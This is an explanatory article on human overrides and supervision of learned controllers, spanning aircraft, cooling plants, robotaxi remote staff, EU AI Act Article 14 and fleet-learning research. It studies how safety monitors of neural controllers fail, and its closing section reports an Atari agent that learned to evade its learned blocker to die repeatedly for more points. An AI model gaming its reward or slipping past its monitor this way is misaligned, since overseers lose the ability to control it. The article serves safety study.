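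The manual wheel met the requirement for a separate path, but it didn't give the crew enough physical control at the speed where they needed it. An override that works on the ground, or early in a failure, may be useless a minute later because the failure can make the machine harder to control. Tests therefore have to cover the worst state in which someone might use the override.

WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* calls the engineers' assumptions about how pilots would react faulty and outdated. KSL's *US House report* notes that the FAA required MCAS to use data from two sensors before the aircraft could return to service. Comparing two sensors doesn't reveal which one is wrong, but a disagreement is reason enough to keep MCAS off. Boeing's redesign also addresses the repeated commands by letting MCAS act only once each time the nose rises too far, and the pilots'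 lack of authority by limiting MCAS to a force they can counter by pulling on the column.

### NASA's neural network in an F-15

NASA let a neural network adjust the controls of a modified F-15 while the network was still learning in flight, hoping that such networks could help pilots control damaged aircraft. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes one test in which an abrupt change in the aircraft's stability simulated damage.

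The network ran on a research computer that had no duplicate. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) explains that the engineers therefore planned for the worst command the network could send, a hardover, which moves a control surface rapidly and holds it there. The conventional control laws ran on a separate quad-redundant system, which checked the network's commands and could drop them. The pilot used a cockpit panel to choose which network to engage and with what settings.

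The first monitor compared the aircraft's speed, angles and accelerations with fixed limits, and switched back to the conventional laws if any of them went out of range. In simulation, it acted too late after a hardover in pitch. It disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it on to about 10.5 g. After a hardover in roll, the monitor did nothing because the sideways acceleration stayed just within its limit, although the engineers considered the aircraft's response unacceptable.

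The engineers then added a floating limiter, which checks the network's command instead of the aircraft's motion. It keeps a slowly drifting window around the command. The network can move the controls at full speed inside the window. If the command keeps moving in one direction, it reaches the edge, where the limiter holds it back and signals the network to stop learning. If the command stays at the edge for another 0.1 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, the conventional control laws take over. With the limiter, the same pitch hardover peaked at about 2.3 g.

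The pilot had also specified that the jolt from a disengagement should not exceed 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways beyond steady flight. Since an aircraft in level flight already experiences 1 g, a peak of 2.3 g is a change of 1.3 g and meets the vertical limit. The original monitor allowed a change of 9.5 g.

Safety limits like these have drawbacks. In a few simulations of the most severe failures, the limiter disengaged the network almost immediately, even though the network was meant to handle severe damage. A wrong command that grows slowly enough can also stay inside the moving window, leaving only the fixed limits on the command and the motion to catch it.

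The US Air Force later kept a similar, older protection when it installed machine-learning models in the X-62A, a modified F-16. The Air Current reports that the aircraft's "safety trips", which engineers had proven in the late 1990s, still monitor more than 200 limits. Neither aircraft relied on the network to signal its own failure.

### An exit from automatic cooling

People have much more time to override a cooling plant than an aircraft. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that controls the cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks predict how different settings would affect energy use, and the system chooses the settings that should use the least energy within its safety constraints. The local control system checks these settings against its own constraints before applying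 them.

Operators can leave AI control at any time, and their commands override the AI's. When they do leave, the plant returns smoothly to the conventional rules it used before. Google also gave up some energy savings for safety by confining the system to a narrower operating range than it could have. The savings still averaged around 30 percent.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials of a similar algorithm, run with the building-systems company Trane at a university and a commercial building. The conventional controller runs the plant by default. The learned controller sends recommendations, but they have no effect until an operator flips a switch. If the learned controller breaks a constraint by more than a tolerated amount, or finds no permissible action, the conventional controller takes over again.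 The researchers and Trane could each also switch the learned controller off if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations, and Trane then had to flip the switch by hand to turn it back on. The learned controller saved about 9 and 13 percent of the energy at the two sites.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that the evidence from the two buildings comes from field experiments, not from broad, lasting use. It also does not count Google's data centres as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning, because there is no public primary source. Whether they used reinforcement learning matters little for the override, because an operator needs the same way to take over from any controller that relies on trained networks.

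It is harder to tell how much the exits contributed to safety, because Gamble and Gao do not report how often operators used them or what would have happened if they had not. But operators who switch off the learned cooling controller have a better fallback than the 737 MAX pilots did. They get back a conventional controller that ran the plant before and can run it indefinitely. When the pilots cut the power to the trim motor, the aircraft was already far out of trim and they had only a stiff wheel to correct it.

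### Article 14 and the power to intervene

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these design choices a legal duty for systems that it classifies as high-risk. Article 14, which INNOQ's *Article 14* reproduces, requires providers to design such systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Overseers should be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises. According to the wording given by activeMind.legal, they must also be able to

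- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

The last three words would seem to rule out a button that just cuts the power to a walking robot.

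These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These systems include AI used in critical infrastructure, so the rules could cover a learned controller that protects a power network. For high-risk AI built into products under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the rules now apply from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

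Cars and aircraft come under separate EU laws, and Article 14 does not apply to them directly. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that Articles 102 to 109 of the Act require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules under those laws. The oversight requirements for a European version of the shuttle bus would therefore depend on what the Commission writes into the vehicle rules.

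Critics worry that a law like this can give a person a duty without real power. The expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people treat human oversight as a cure-all and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is watching it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on the companies that provide AI systems, does not adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. It also doubts that authorities can easily enforce a requirement about overseers' awareness. An employer might train the attendant on automation bias and still schedule her for an eight-hour shift with almost nothing to do.

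The operator in the Tempe crash had a duty to take over in an emergency. Uber's software warned her only 0.2 seconds before impact, but she could have been watching the road. If the software had failed in a way that an attentive person could not see, she would have had the same duty but no way to carry it out.

Article 14 requires more than providing a person and a button, because people must be able to oversee the system "effectively". An override that comes too late or needs too much force would be hard to call effective. But the article sets no minimum time to respond and no maximum force, so much depends on how providers and authorities test the override. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each safety property should have a measurable signal, a predetermined response and a named person responsible for escalation. That would at least show on paper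 whether the responsible person can do anything useful when the signal comes.

### Injected faults and drills

Engineers can test an override directly by causing a failure on purpose and then using the override, a method called fault injection. They can derive a different fault from each design requirement for the bus.

| Requirement | Fault to inject | The override passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Separate path | Freeze the learned controller's computer | The button still stops the bus |
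| Clear priority | Command full acceleration while the attendant brakes | The bus brakes as hard as usual |
| Visible sign of command | Disconnect the learned controller without warning | The attendant can tell at once that nobody is steering |
| Physical authority | Run the steering motor at full torque | The weakest attendant can still turn the wheel |
| No return without consent | Have the learned controller request command after an override | It stays out of command until she confirms |
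| Smooth transfer | Let the backup's integral build up, then switch | The command does not jump |

The timing of a fault can matter as much as its type, because a command that is harmless in level flight can overload the airframe in a hard turn. NASA's engineers therefore ran each manoeuvre in their simulator many times, inserting a single hardover half a second later in each run, so a 20-second manoeuvre produced 40 tests. If any run put more than 80 percent of the design limit load on a part of the aircraft, the engineers did not fly that test unless further analysis cleared it. In one case, the loads on the forward fuselage stayed well below 80 percent of the design limit with the floating limiter but exceeded 200 percent without it.

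A team that tests only obvious faults, such as hardovers, will learn little about faults that are hard to notice. To imitate the bus's smooth drive along the tar, engineers could add a steering error that grows by a fraction of a degree each second and see whether anyone notices it in time for the override to work.

A company can test the person by running the same faults as drills on a closed track, with a foam wall in place of a real one. The drills measure the probability of failure on demand, which is the share of times a safeguard fails when it is needed. This is more useful than failures per hour for a safeguard that is rarely needed. By the rule for clean test records, a backup must handle about 300 demands without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that it fails less than once in 100 demands. Showing at the same confidence that attendants fail less than once in 10 takes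 29 drills without a failure, or 46 with one.

Attendants tend to perform better in drills than they would in a real failure, because when they know a drill is coming, they watch for it. The most informative drill is probably an attendant's first, run without notice in the middle of an uneventful shift. A company can run that drill only once per attendant, so the 29 drills need 29 attendants.

A backup can also break while nobody is using it, and stay broken until the next test or the next emergency. If such hidden faults occur at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour and the company tests the backup every $T$ hours, a fault remains for $T/2$ hours on average before a test reveals it. The average failure probability on demand is then about

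$$\frac{\lambda T}{2}.$$

If a brake valve jams on average once in 50,000 hours, testing it every 1,000 hours leaves about a 1 percent chance that it is jammed when needed, and testing every 100 hours leaves about 0.1 percent. These estimates assume that the test reveals the fault. Pressing the button while the bus is parked may show that the valve opens, but not that the brakes can stop a full bus on a slope.

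The success rate also affects whether people should attempt an override alone or arrange the handover with the machine. *Flip-Team* (2026) examines this with a mathematical model, using a simulated system and no human participants. Let $p$ be the probability that an override succeeds, $H$ and $A$ the costs of a takeover for the person and the machine, and $V$ the benefit of having the person in control. In this kind of model, the person should override unilaterally if

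$$\frac{H}{p} \le V \le \frac{A}{1-p}.$$

Below that range a takeover is not worth its cost, and above it both sides agree to a handover. No value of $V$ falls in the range unless $p$ is at least $H/(H+A)$. If a takeover costs the person twice as much as it costs the machine, an override therefore has to succeed at least two times in three. In the simulation, unilateral overrides became worthwhile at a success rate of about 68 percent, and at 90 percent they were the best choice in 32 of 40 time steps. The model is less useful for a controller that has lost its competence, because nobody can rely on such a controller to agree to a handover. A high success rate is therefore more important than the model suggests.

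### Adding up the layers

With measured failure probabilities, engineers can estimate how often all the protection fails together. Suppose the learned controller has one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours, the automatic backup fails on 1 demand in 100, and the person fails on 1 in 10. If these failures are independent, the rate of uncontained failures is

$$10^{-4} \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{10} = 10^{-7} \text{ per hour,}$$

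or one in 10 million hours. A fleet of 100 buses that each run 3,000 hours a year would have one about every 33 years.

Now suppose that in 5 percent of the dangerous failures, a single cause defeats both the backup and the person. In thick fog, for instance, the laser scanner may not measure the distance to a wall that the attendant cannot see either. The other 95 percent of failures still meet two independent safeguards, so the rate becomes

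$$10^{-4} \times \left(0.05 + 0.95 \times \frac{1}{1000}\right) \approx 5.1 \times 10^{-6} \text{ per hour.}$$

This is about 50 times higher, and the same fleet would have roughly three uncontained failures every two years.

When shared causes are this frequent, improving either safeguard does little to lower the total failure rate. A backup that failed a tenth as often would lower it by less than 2 percent, while halving the share of failures that have a shared cause would nearly halve it. For shared causes to add no more risk than independent failures do, they could account for only about one dangerous failure in 1,000. Few tests are large enough to show that, so the evidence has to come mostly from design features such as separate power supplies, separate sensors and a brake path that shares no software.

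A second neural network would add little separation, since it often shares the first one's data and blind spots, as Dai and colleagues note for hospitals. A person has the advantage of different blind spots, but darkness, fog and glare affect people and networks alike.

Even without a shared cause, the attendant's average success rate can be the wrong number to use. The formula should use the probability that she fails when the backup has already failed. Those cases are probably harder than average, and she may also have waited because she expected the backup to act. If she fails in half of them instead of one in ten, the combined failure rate is five times the independent estimate. A drill in which the backup works normally cannot reveal this, so testers should disable the backup in some drills without telling her.

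## Remote staff who supervise many machines

Putting an attendant on every shuttle bus requires one employee per vehicle. Most driverless fleets instead rely on a small remote staff who help whichever vehicle is in difficulty. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 such people on duty at any time in February 2026 for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They respond to requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously. This works well as long as the requests are spread out and the staff answer them correctly.

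### Advice or control

Suppose a delivery van blocks a self-driving bus's lane. In remote assistance, an off-site operator draws a path around the van, and the bus follows it only if its own sensors show that the path is clear. In remote driving, the operator steers the bus directly, using a steering wheel in an office.

| | Remote assistance | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the movement | The controller on board | The distant person |
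| Tolerable delay | Seconds, if the machine is in a safe place and checks the advice again before moving | A fraction of a second, and less at higher speed |
| If the link drops | The machine has to manage without the advice | The machine has lost its driver, so an automatic system has to stop it |
| Main danger | A wrong answer that the machine cannot check | Late or missing commands |

Delay matters more in remote driving because the person sees an old picture and the command takes time to arrive. With a delay of 250 milliseconds in each direction, a bus moving at 8 metres per second travels 4 metres before even an instant reaction could affect it. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It found no research or federal standard that sets a delay limit for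 remote assistance.

A low speed limit makes remote driving much less sensitive to delay. If the picture and the command together take 0.4 seconds to arrive, a car moves 1.8 metres in that time at 10 mph but only 36 centimetres at 2 mph.

### Seven companies answer a senator

On 3 February 2026 Senator Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, sent 14 questions about remote staff to seven companies that run automated vehicles. The table combines information from their letters with figures that some of them later gave his office.

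| | Staff location | One-way delay | Remote driving | If the link drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | No | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | No | Not stated |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | No | Moves to or keeps a safe position and stops |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No | Comes to a safe state |
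| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | Yes, up to 10 mph | Not stated |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad | No, apart from an unused tool for moving a stopped car | Drives on to a suitable place and pulls over |
| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 ms | No | Can pull over by itself |

Aurora (2026) explains the common position that remote staff offer suggestions and the truck acts on them only if it can do so safely. The company requires the truck to stay safe even if nobody responds.

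Tesla allows its staff to drive a car remotely as a last resort. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits them to 10 mph. Tesla says this lets them move a badly placed car immediately instead of waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it. The system checks the quality of the connection before it accepts any commands, but Tesla did not explain what the car does if the link fails while someone is driving it, a question that matters more for Tesla than for the other six companies.

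Waymo has a more limited tool for a car that has stopped partly in the lane of a fast road. A specially trained employee could prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering held at fixed angles. Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

Waymo was also the only company with remote staff overseas. About half of them work in the Philippines and hold a Philippine driver's licence rather than an American one. Markey's office considers this a safety risk because traffic rules differ between countries. Waymo replies that it trains these staff on the rules where its cars drive, checks their driving records and leaves the most complex emergencies to a team in the United States. The other six companies require an American licence, although Motional makes an exception for a few people who cannot get one because of a disability.

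Waymo and Markey's office also disagree about how much distance matters to the delay. Waymo argues that the route through the network matters more, since its two American centres have the same delay despite being over 1,000 miles apart. Markey's office answers that Waymo's own figures show a longer delay from abroad. Light in a glass fibre takes about 55 milliseconds to travel the roughly 11,000 kilometres between San Francisco and the Philippines, so distance probably explains about half of the extra 100 milliseconds. But a tenth of a second hardly matters for remote assistance, because a person takes seconds to look at the scene and reply.

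Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while shifts at May Mobility last 7 hours and 45 minutes, with a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. People who answer requests have more to do than the operators in vigilance experiments, but they may still become less careful after hours of routine questions.

None of the seven companies would disclose how often its remote staff step in. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and said its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests for help before anyone answers. May Mobility said companies measure these rates differently, so the numbers could mislead. Both also withheld their internal policies and any account of crashes or near misses in which remote assistance played a part. Motional said it had had none.

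The objection to counting raw requests is reasonable, but the companies could instead report how often an answer changed what a vehicle did and how long vehicles waited for answers. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 percent. This suggests that its cars got better at passing such obstacles, but without the total number of interactions, it does not show whether they needed help less often overall.

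Markey's office also argues that if a car stops when it loses contact with its remote staff, it must depend on them. Motional describes stopping as caution. A car that can pull over by itself does not need remote staff to be safe at that moment, but it may need them to start moving again, and it can block the road while stopped. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey asked NHTSA to investigate. He also plans a bill that would set standards for where remote staff are located, their qualifications, the permitted delay and what companies must report, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026).

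### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But sometimes a car first sends a request for remote staff to confirm that it may cross, and it waits at the junction until somebody answers.

According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission, the first traffic signals failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars crossed the dark junctions without notable trouble. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began calling cars back because some of its facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

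The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Cyprus Mail and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo acknowledges that the backlog of requests delayed some answers and added to the congestion. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that the commission counts, meaning that a car stands for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. In over 96 percent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, at most 63, people had to fetch the car.

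The 1,593 stops are an imperfect measure of the problem. Waymo points out that they include cars stuck in ordinary traffic jams, and that it cannot always tell whether a car needed the help it received. But the count also leaves out a car that blocked a junction for a minute and a half. Waymo knows of two cases in which first responders had to move one of its cars. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative told the commission in January that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

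Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment, when it had far fewer cars. The precaution is sensible when one car reaches a dark signal, but in a power cut hundreds of cars request confirmation from the same few people at the same time.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so its staff can respond sooner. Staff can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more information and reduces the number of requests they send. The company also promised to improve its emergency plans and its training for first responders.

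These changes should help in the next power cut, but an earthquake would raise different questions, such as whether a cracked road is passable. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Cyprus Mail that regulators should make companies prove they can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Both think operators should need further permits once their fleets exceed a certain size. California's motor vehicle department said it was already working on rules for remote drivers.

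More staff would not help if the cars could not reach them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disabled cellular networks, and warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could cause serious problems in a natural disaster. Waymo blames the backlog for its delays, but a longer power cut could well have caused both a backlog and lost connections. Cars that receive no answer need a rule for leaving the junction on their own, or they may block it as the cars in Wuhan blocked fast roads.

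### How a queue forms

A simple calculation shows how a staff that is normally more than large enough can suddenly fall behind. Waymo has not published its request rates, so the rates and answer times here are assumptions. Suppose that 70 people serve 3,000 cars, each car sends one request an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds of a person's time. If $\lambda$ is the number of requests per hour and $s$ the time per answer in hours, the average number of busy people is

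$$\lambda s = 3{,}000 \times \frac{30}{3{,}600} = 25.$$

If the requests arrive independently, the number of busy staff is nearly always between 15 and 35, and almost no car has to wait. A manager might reasonably conclude that the company has too many staff.

Now the power fails in part of the city, and 800 of the cars each send a request every five minutes. Those cars send 9,600 requests an hour and the other 2,200 send one each, for a total of 11,800. The staff can answer only $70 \times 120 = 8{,}400$ an hour, so the queue grows by 3,400 an hour. After ten minutes about 570 requests are waiting, and a car that joins the queue at that point waits roughly four minutes.

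This estimate is somewhat too pessimistic if a waiting car sends no further requests. Suppose each of the 800 cars sends its next request five minutes after its last answer, and each of the other cars does so after an hour. The queue then levels off at about 300 cars, and each waits a little over two minutes, which still counts as a stoppage under the commission's definition. The estimate may also be too optimistic, because cars stuck behind waiting cars may also send requests, and a person may need more than 30 seconds to assess a confusing junction. At 45 seconds per answer, the staff can handle only 5,600 requests an hour.

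The 70 people on duty can keep up with requests as long as no more than about 490 cars are in the blackout. Beyond that, requests arrive faster than the staff can answer them, and the wait keeps growing. To keep up with all 800 cars, the company would need at least 99 people on duty, 29 more than it has. Alternatively, it could halve the request rate of the affected cars, for example by sending them a notice of the blackout. Total requests would fall to 7,000 an hour, and the queue would disappear without extra staff.

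An early alert is valuable for the same reason. If the company acts after ten minutes and requests return to their normal rate, the staff can clear the 570 waiting requests in just over six minutes. In San Francisco, Waymo took almost an hour after the surge to suspend its service.

When requests queue up, the order in which staff answer them also matters. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. If car A is blocking cars B and C, answering B and C first achieves nothing. Staff who handle each request separately may not notice this, so the software that distributes requests should use the cars' positions to put A first.

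### The wrong answer in Austin

Prompt answers help only if they are right. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so traffic had to stop. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to approach from the opposite direction.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a Waymo car in Austin that correctly stopped for a school bus, then passed it after a remote employee gave the car a wrong answer. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it, and the Waymo car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle then passed the bus, and an employee in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms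 were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Nobody was hurt. The incident was one of several in which Waymo cars passed stopped school buses in Austin.

Markey's office asks whether the employee had an American licence and whether a slow connection delivered outdated information. Neither seems a likely explanation. The employee worked in Michigan, and the licence problem the office found at Waymo concerns staff overseas. The stop arms were still out when the car drove off, so a picture a fraction of a second old would probably have shown them too. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause or described what the employee could see.

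The companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. That assurance is more convincing for advice about a path than for advice about signals. If a person suggests a path and a cyclist is about to enter it, the car can detect the cyclist and wait, as a Waymo car did in a video that the company cites. But the Austin car presumably sent its question about the signals because its software's own reading of them was too uncertain. It had little basis for rejecting the answer, so in practice the employee decided whether the car would move.

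Several changes might have prevented the error, though without the NTSB's findings we can't tell which would have mattered most.

The first is a better view. A still picture can show a flashing light while it is off, and a passing vehicle can hide a stop arm. A few seconds of video, with an enlarged view of the side of the bus, would reduce both problems. The video should also show when the car recorded it.

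The wording could also be clearer, because the question combines whether the vehicle is a school bus with whether its signals are active, and "No" does not show which part the employee meant to answer. A better question would be "Are the stop arms out?", with the answers "yes", "no" and "can't tell". Only "no" should allow the car to move. An employee who has to choose between "yes" and "no" may guess, whereas "can't tell" keeps the car where it is and causes a short delay.

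A second check could catch remaining errors. Suppose one answer in 1,000 wrongly clears a car to pass a school bus. If two people had to agree and made their mistakes independently, this would happen once in a million cases. But if a poor picture causes a tenth of the errors and misleads both people, it would happen about once in 10,000. The second person should therefore see a different camera's view or a later picture. The extra work would be small. If 1 percent of the 3,000 hourly requests in the queueing example concerned school buses, the second checks would take a quarter of one person's time.

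The car could also avoid the question by waiting until the bus drives away or folds in its stop arms. It would need a person only if the bus stayed unusually long, for instance because it had broken down.

### Which robot gets help first

When several machines need help and few people are free, software can decide who helps which machine. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies this for fleets of robots that share one learned controller and keep learning from the people who help them. The robots are trained with the DAgger method described earlier, except that the experts can attend to only some of them at any moment.

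At each time step, the software gives every robot a priority score and assigns free supervisors to the robots with the highest scores. A supervisor who has taken over a robot stays with it for a minimum time, so that supervisors do not switch constantly between robots. A robot with a score of zero gets no help even if a supervisor is free, which avoids unnecessary interruptions.

The researchers' own scoring rule, C.U.R., gives first priority to robots that have failed and cannot continue without a person, such as a humanoid that has fallen over. It then ranks robots whose controller is uncertain, measured by how much several networks disagree about the next command, followed by robots that a trained network predicts are likely to fail soon. At the start of a run, however, the rule leaves failed robots as they are and assigns the supervisors to teach the others, because a poor controller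 would soon fail again after a reset.

To compare scoring rules, the researchers defined the return on human effort. For $M$ supervisors and $N$ robots, it is the expected value of

$$\frac{M}{N} \times \frac{\text{total reward}}{1 + \text{total human time}}.$$

If 10 supervisors help 100 robots, which complete 500 tasks while using 49 units of human time, the return is $(10/100) \times 500/(1 + 49) = 1$. A rule can raise the return by increasing the number of tasks the robots complete or by reducing the human time they use.

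Hoque and colleagues simulated 100 robots and 10 supervisors, using well-trained programs in place of human supervisors, on three tasks: walking on two legs, walking on four legs and turning a cube in a robot hand. C.U.R. achieved a higher return on human effort than the alternatives, up to 8.8 times as high. The researchers then tested the trained controllers for another 10,000 time steps in which the supervisors only reset failed robots.

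| How the controller learned | Two legs: successes / resets | Four legs: successes / resets | Hand: successes / resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded demonstrations only | 0 / 11,925 | 33 / 1,134 | 70 / 523 |
| Help for random robots | 746 / 340 | 207 / 232 | 7,360 / 2,954 |
| Help for the most uncertain, then failed robots | 618 / 570 | 257 / 109 | 3,032 / 1,765 |
| C.U.R. | 771 / 289 | 257 / 64 | 6,033 / 2,344 |
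| Supervisor program in control | 894 / 115 | 293 / 1 | 21,609 / 1,202 |

Most of the improvement over recorded demonstrations came from correcting the robots while they worked, regardless of which robots received help. C.U.R. had the most successes, or tied for the most, on the two walking tasks, but choosing robots at random did nearly as well on the two-legged task and better on the hand task. Each method was run only three times, so the small differences may be due to chance.

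Adding supervisors helped only up to a point. With one supervisor for 100 robots, the walking robots failed faster than the supervisor could reset them, just as the cars in the queueing example send requests faster than the staff can answer. On the same tasks, 50 supervisors achieved hardly more than 25, and 10 gave the best return on human effort.

The researchers also tested the method with two people supervising four real robot arms that pushed blocks. C.U.R. again performed best, but only by a small margin. One reason may be that people often choose freely among equally good actions. A controller that learns from them then appears uncertain even when any of those actions would work, so it requests help it doesn't need.

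Fleet-DAgger would need changes before it could protect people on a road. The return on human effort counts completed tasks, so dropping a cube and hitting a pedestrian would each count as a failed task. C.U.R. also puts a robot that is about to fail behind one that has already failed. That order may suit a warehouse, where a stopped robot produces nothing, but a bus heading for a wall should come before one that is safely parked. Hoque and colleagues mention that a safety-critical fleet might aim to minimise failures instead. They also assume that supervisors understand each robot's situation perfectly and switch between robots without delay, but drivers in takeover experiments needed seconds just to begin responding.

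More recently, researchers have tried to reduce the need for human attention or divide it differently. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes fleets of up to 96 robots that improve a shared controller from their own experience, without further corrections from experts. *HELP* (2026) still relies on people but splits their work between two roles. A floor operator stands near the robots, resets them and presses a key when one is about to fail, and a predictive program can raise the same signal. The system then sends that robot's camera picture to a second person, who takes over the controls using a virtual-reality headset. This second person does not have to watch all the robots, and the floor operator can see the whole scene directly when deciding whether to intervene. The arrangement suits a laboratory or a factory hall but not a robotaxi service, because the company cannot post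 a floor operator at every junction.

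## Correcting the controller and returning it to service

When the attendant on the shuttle bus brakes in front of the wall, she prevents one crash, but the controller hasn't changed. It will follow the fresh tar again the next morning, and so will the controllers of all the other buses in the fleet. Engineers have to correct the software and decide when it is fit to drive again. The attendant's intervention helps them because it shows how a competent person drives in a situation that was missing from the training data.

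### Training on what the person did

The DAgger method needs an expert to label the states that the controller reaches, which is awkward for a human driver. In the simplest version, the controller drives while the person turns a steering wheel that has no effect on the car. In another, a weighted coin toss decides at every step whose command the car follows. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues argue in *HG-DAgger* (2018) that people need to feel the car respond to steer well. The coin toss can make the car seem to respond late, and drivers may then overcorrect.

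In their own method, the person lets the controller drive, takes over when the situation looks unsafe, and keeps sole control until the car is safe again. The computer records the person's commands only during these recoveries, adds them to the training data and retrains the controller. At each takeover it also records how much several networks disagree about the right command. The threshold for doubt is the average disagreement over the last quarter of the takeovers, because the controller is then closest to its final form.

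They tested the method on a road where the car had to weave between parked cars. In simulation, they started the finished controller in awkward positions, with a parked car less than 8 metres ahead in each lane. The controller had a collision about once every 1,650 metres where the disagreement was below the threshold, and about once every 130 metres where the disagreement was above it. The threshold separated safer from more dangerous positions quite well, at least on the kind of road the networks had trained on.

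The researchers also drove a real car among simulated obstacles. The car collided once and left the road six times under plain imitation, did each once under DAgger, and did neither under the new method. The first two controllers drove only about a kilometre each, and by the $3/n$ rule a run of that length without a collision is compatible with three collisions per kilometre. Kelly and colleagues treat the result only as a reason for further tests. They add that the method is unsuitable where a person cannot quickly recognise and react to danger.

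A late takeover also leaves a gap in the data. If the attendant takes over when the bus is already a metre outside its lane, the controller learns from the recording how to steer back from there, but not what it should have done when it first left the lane. Some newer methods also learn from the moment of takeover. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), RLIF treats the start of an intervention as a penalty, which lets reinforcement learning lower the value of the commands that led up to it. RLIF does not assume that the person drives almost perfectly, which helps because people who take over in a hurry often brake or steer too hard. Another method, HIL-SERL, stores each correction both with the demonstrations and with the robot's own experience.

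*UniIntervene++* trains a second program alongside the controller to decide when to intervene, what to do instead and when to return control. A person can still take over as a last resort. This requires less human attention, but the person may then see so few interventions that staying vigilant becomes difficult again.

### Blocking dangerous actions in Atari games

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a program could learn to supervise agents in place of a person. The agents learned three Atari video games by trial and error. At first a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. If the agent chose an action that would cause a catastrophe, the person substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. After 4.5 hours, the researchers trained a network, the blocker, to copy the person's decisions, and it supervised the agent from then on.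 They set the blocker's threshold low so that it would block some harmless actions rather than miss a dangerous one.

Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so the researchers chose an outcome in each game that the agent had to avoid.

| Game | "Catastrophe" | Result with the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
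| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | One per 10,000 frames, down from one per 200 |

Without supervision, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong blocker stopped even an agent trained to seek out the forbidden zone. These catastrophes were easy to prevent because a person could step in at the last moment without any skill at the game. Many driving failures need correcting much earlier.

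In Road Runner, the player is a bird that has to escape from a coyote. Dying at the right moment lets the agent repeat the first level, where it earns more points than on the second. An early version of the blocker prevented most deaths for 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to wait for the coyote in the top right corner of the screen. The bird looks different there than it does in the blocker's training examples, which is probably why the blocker failed to prevent its death. The death rate rose almost to its level without supervision.

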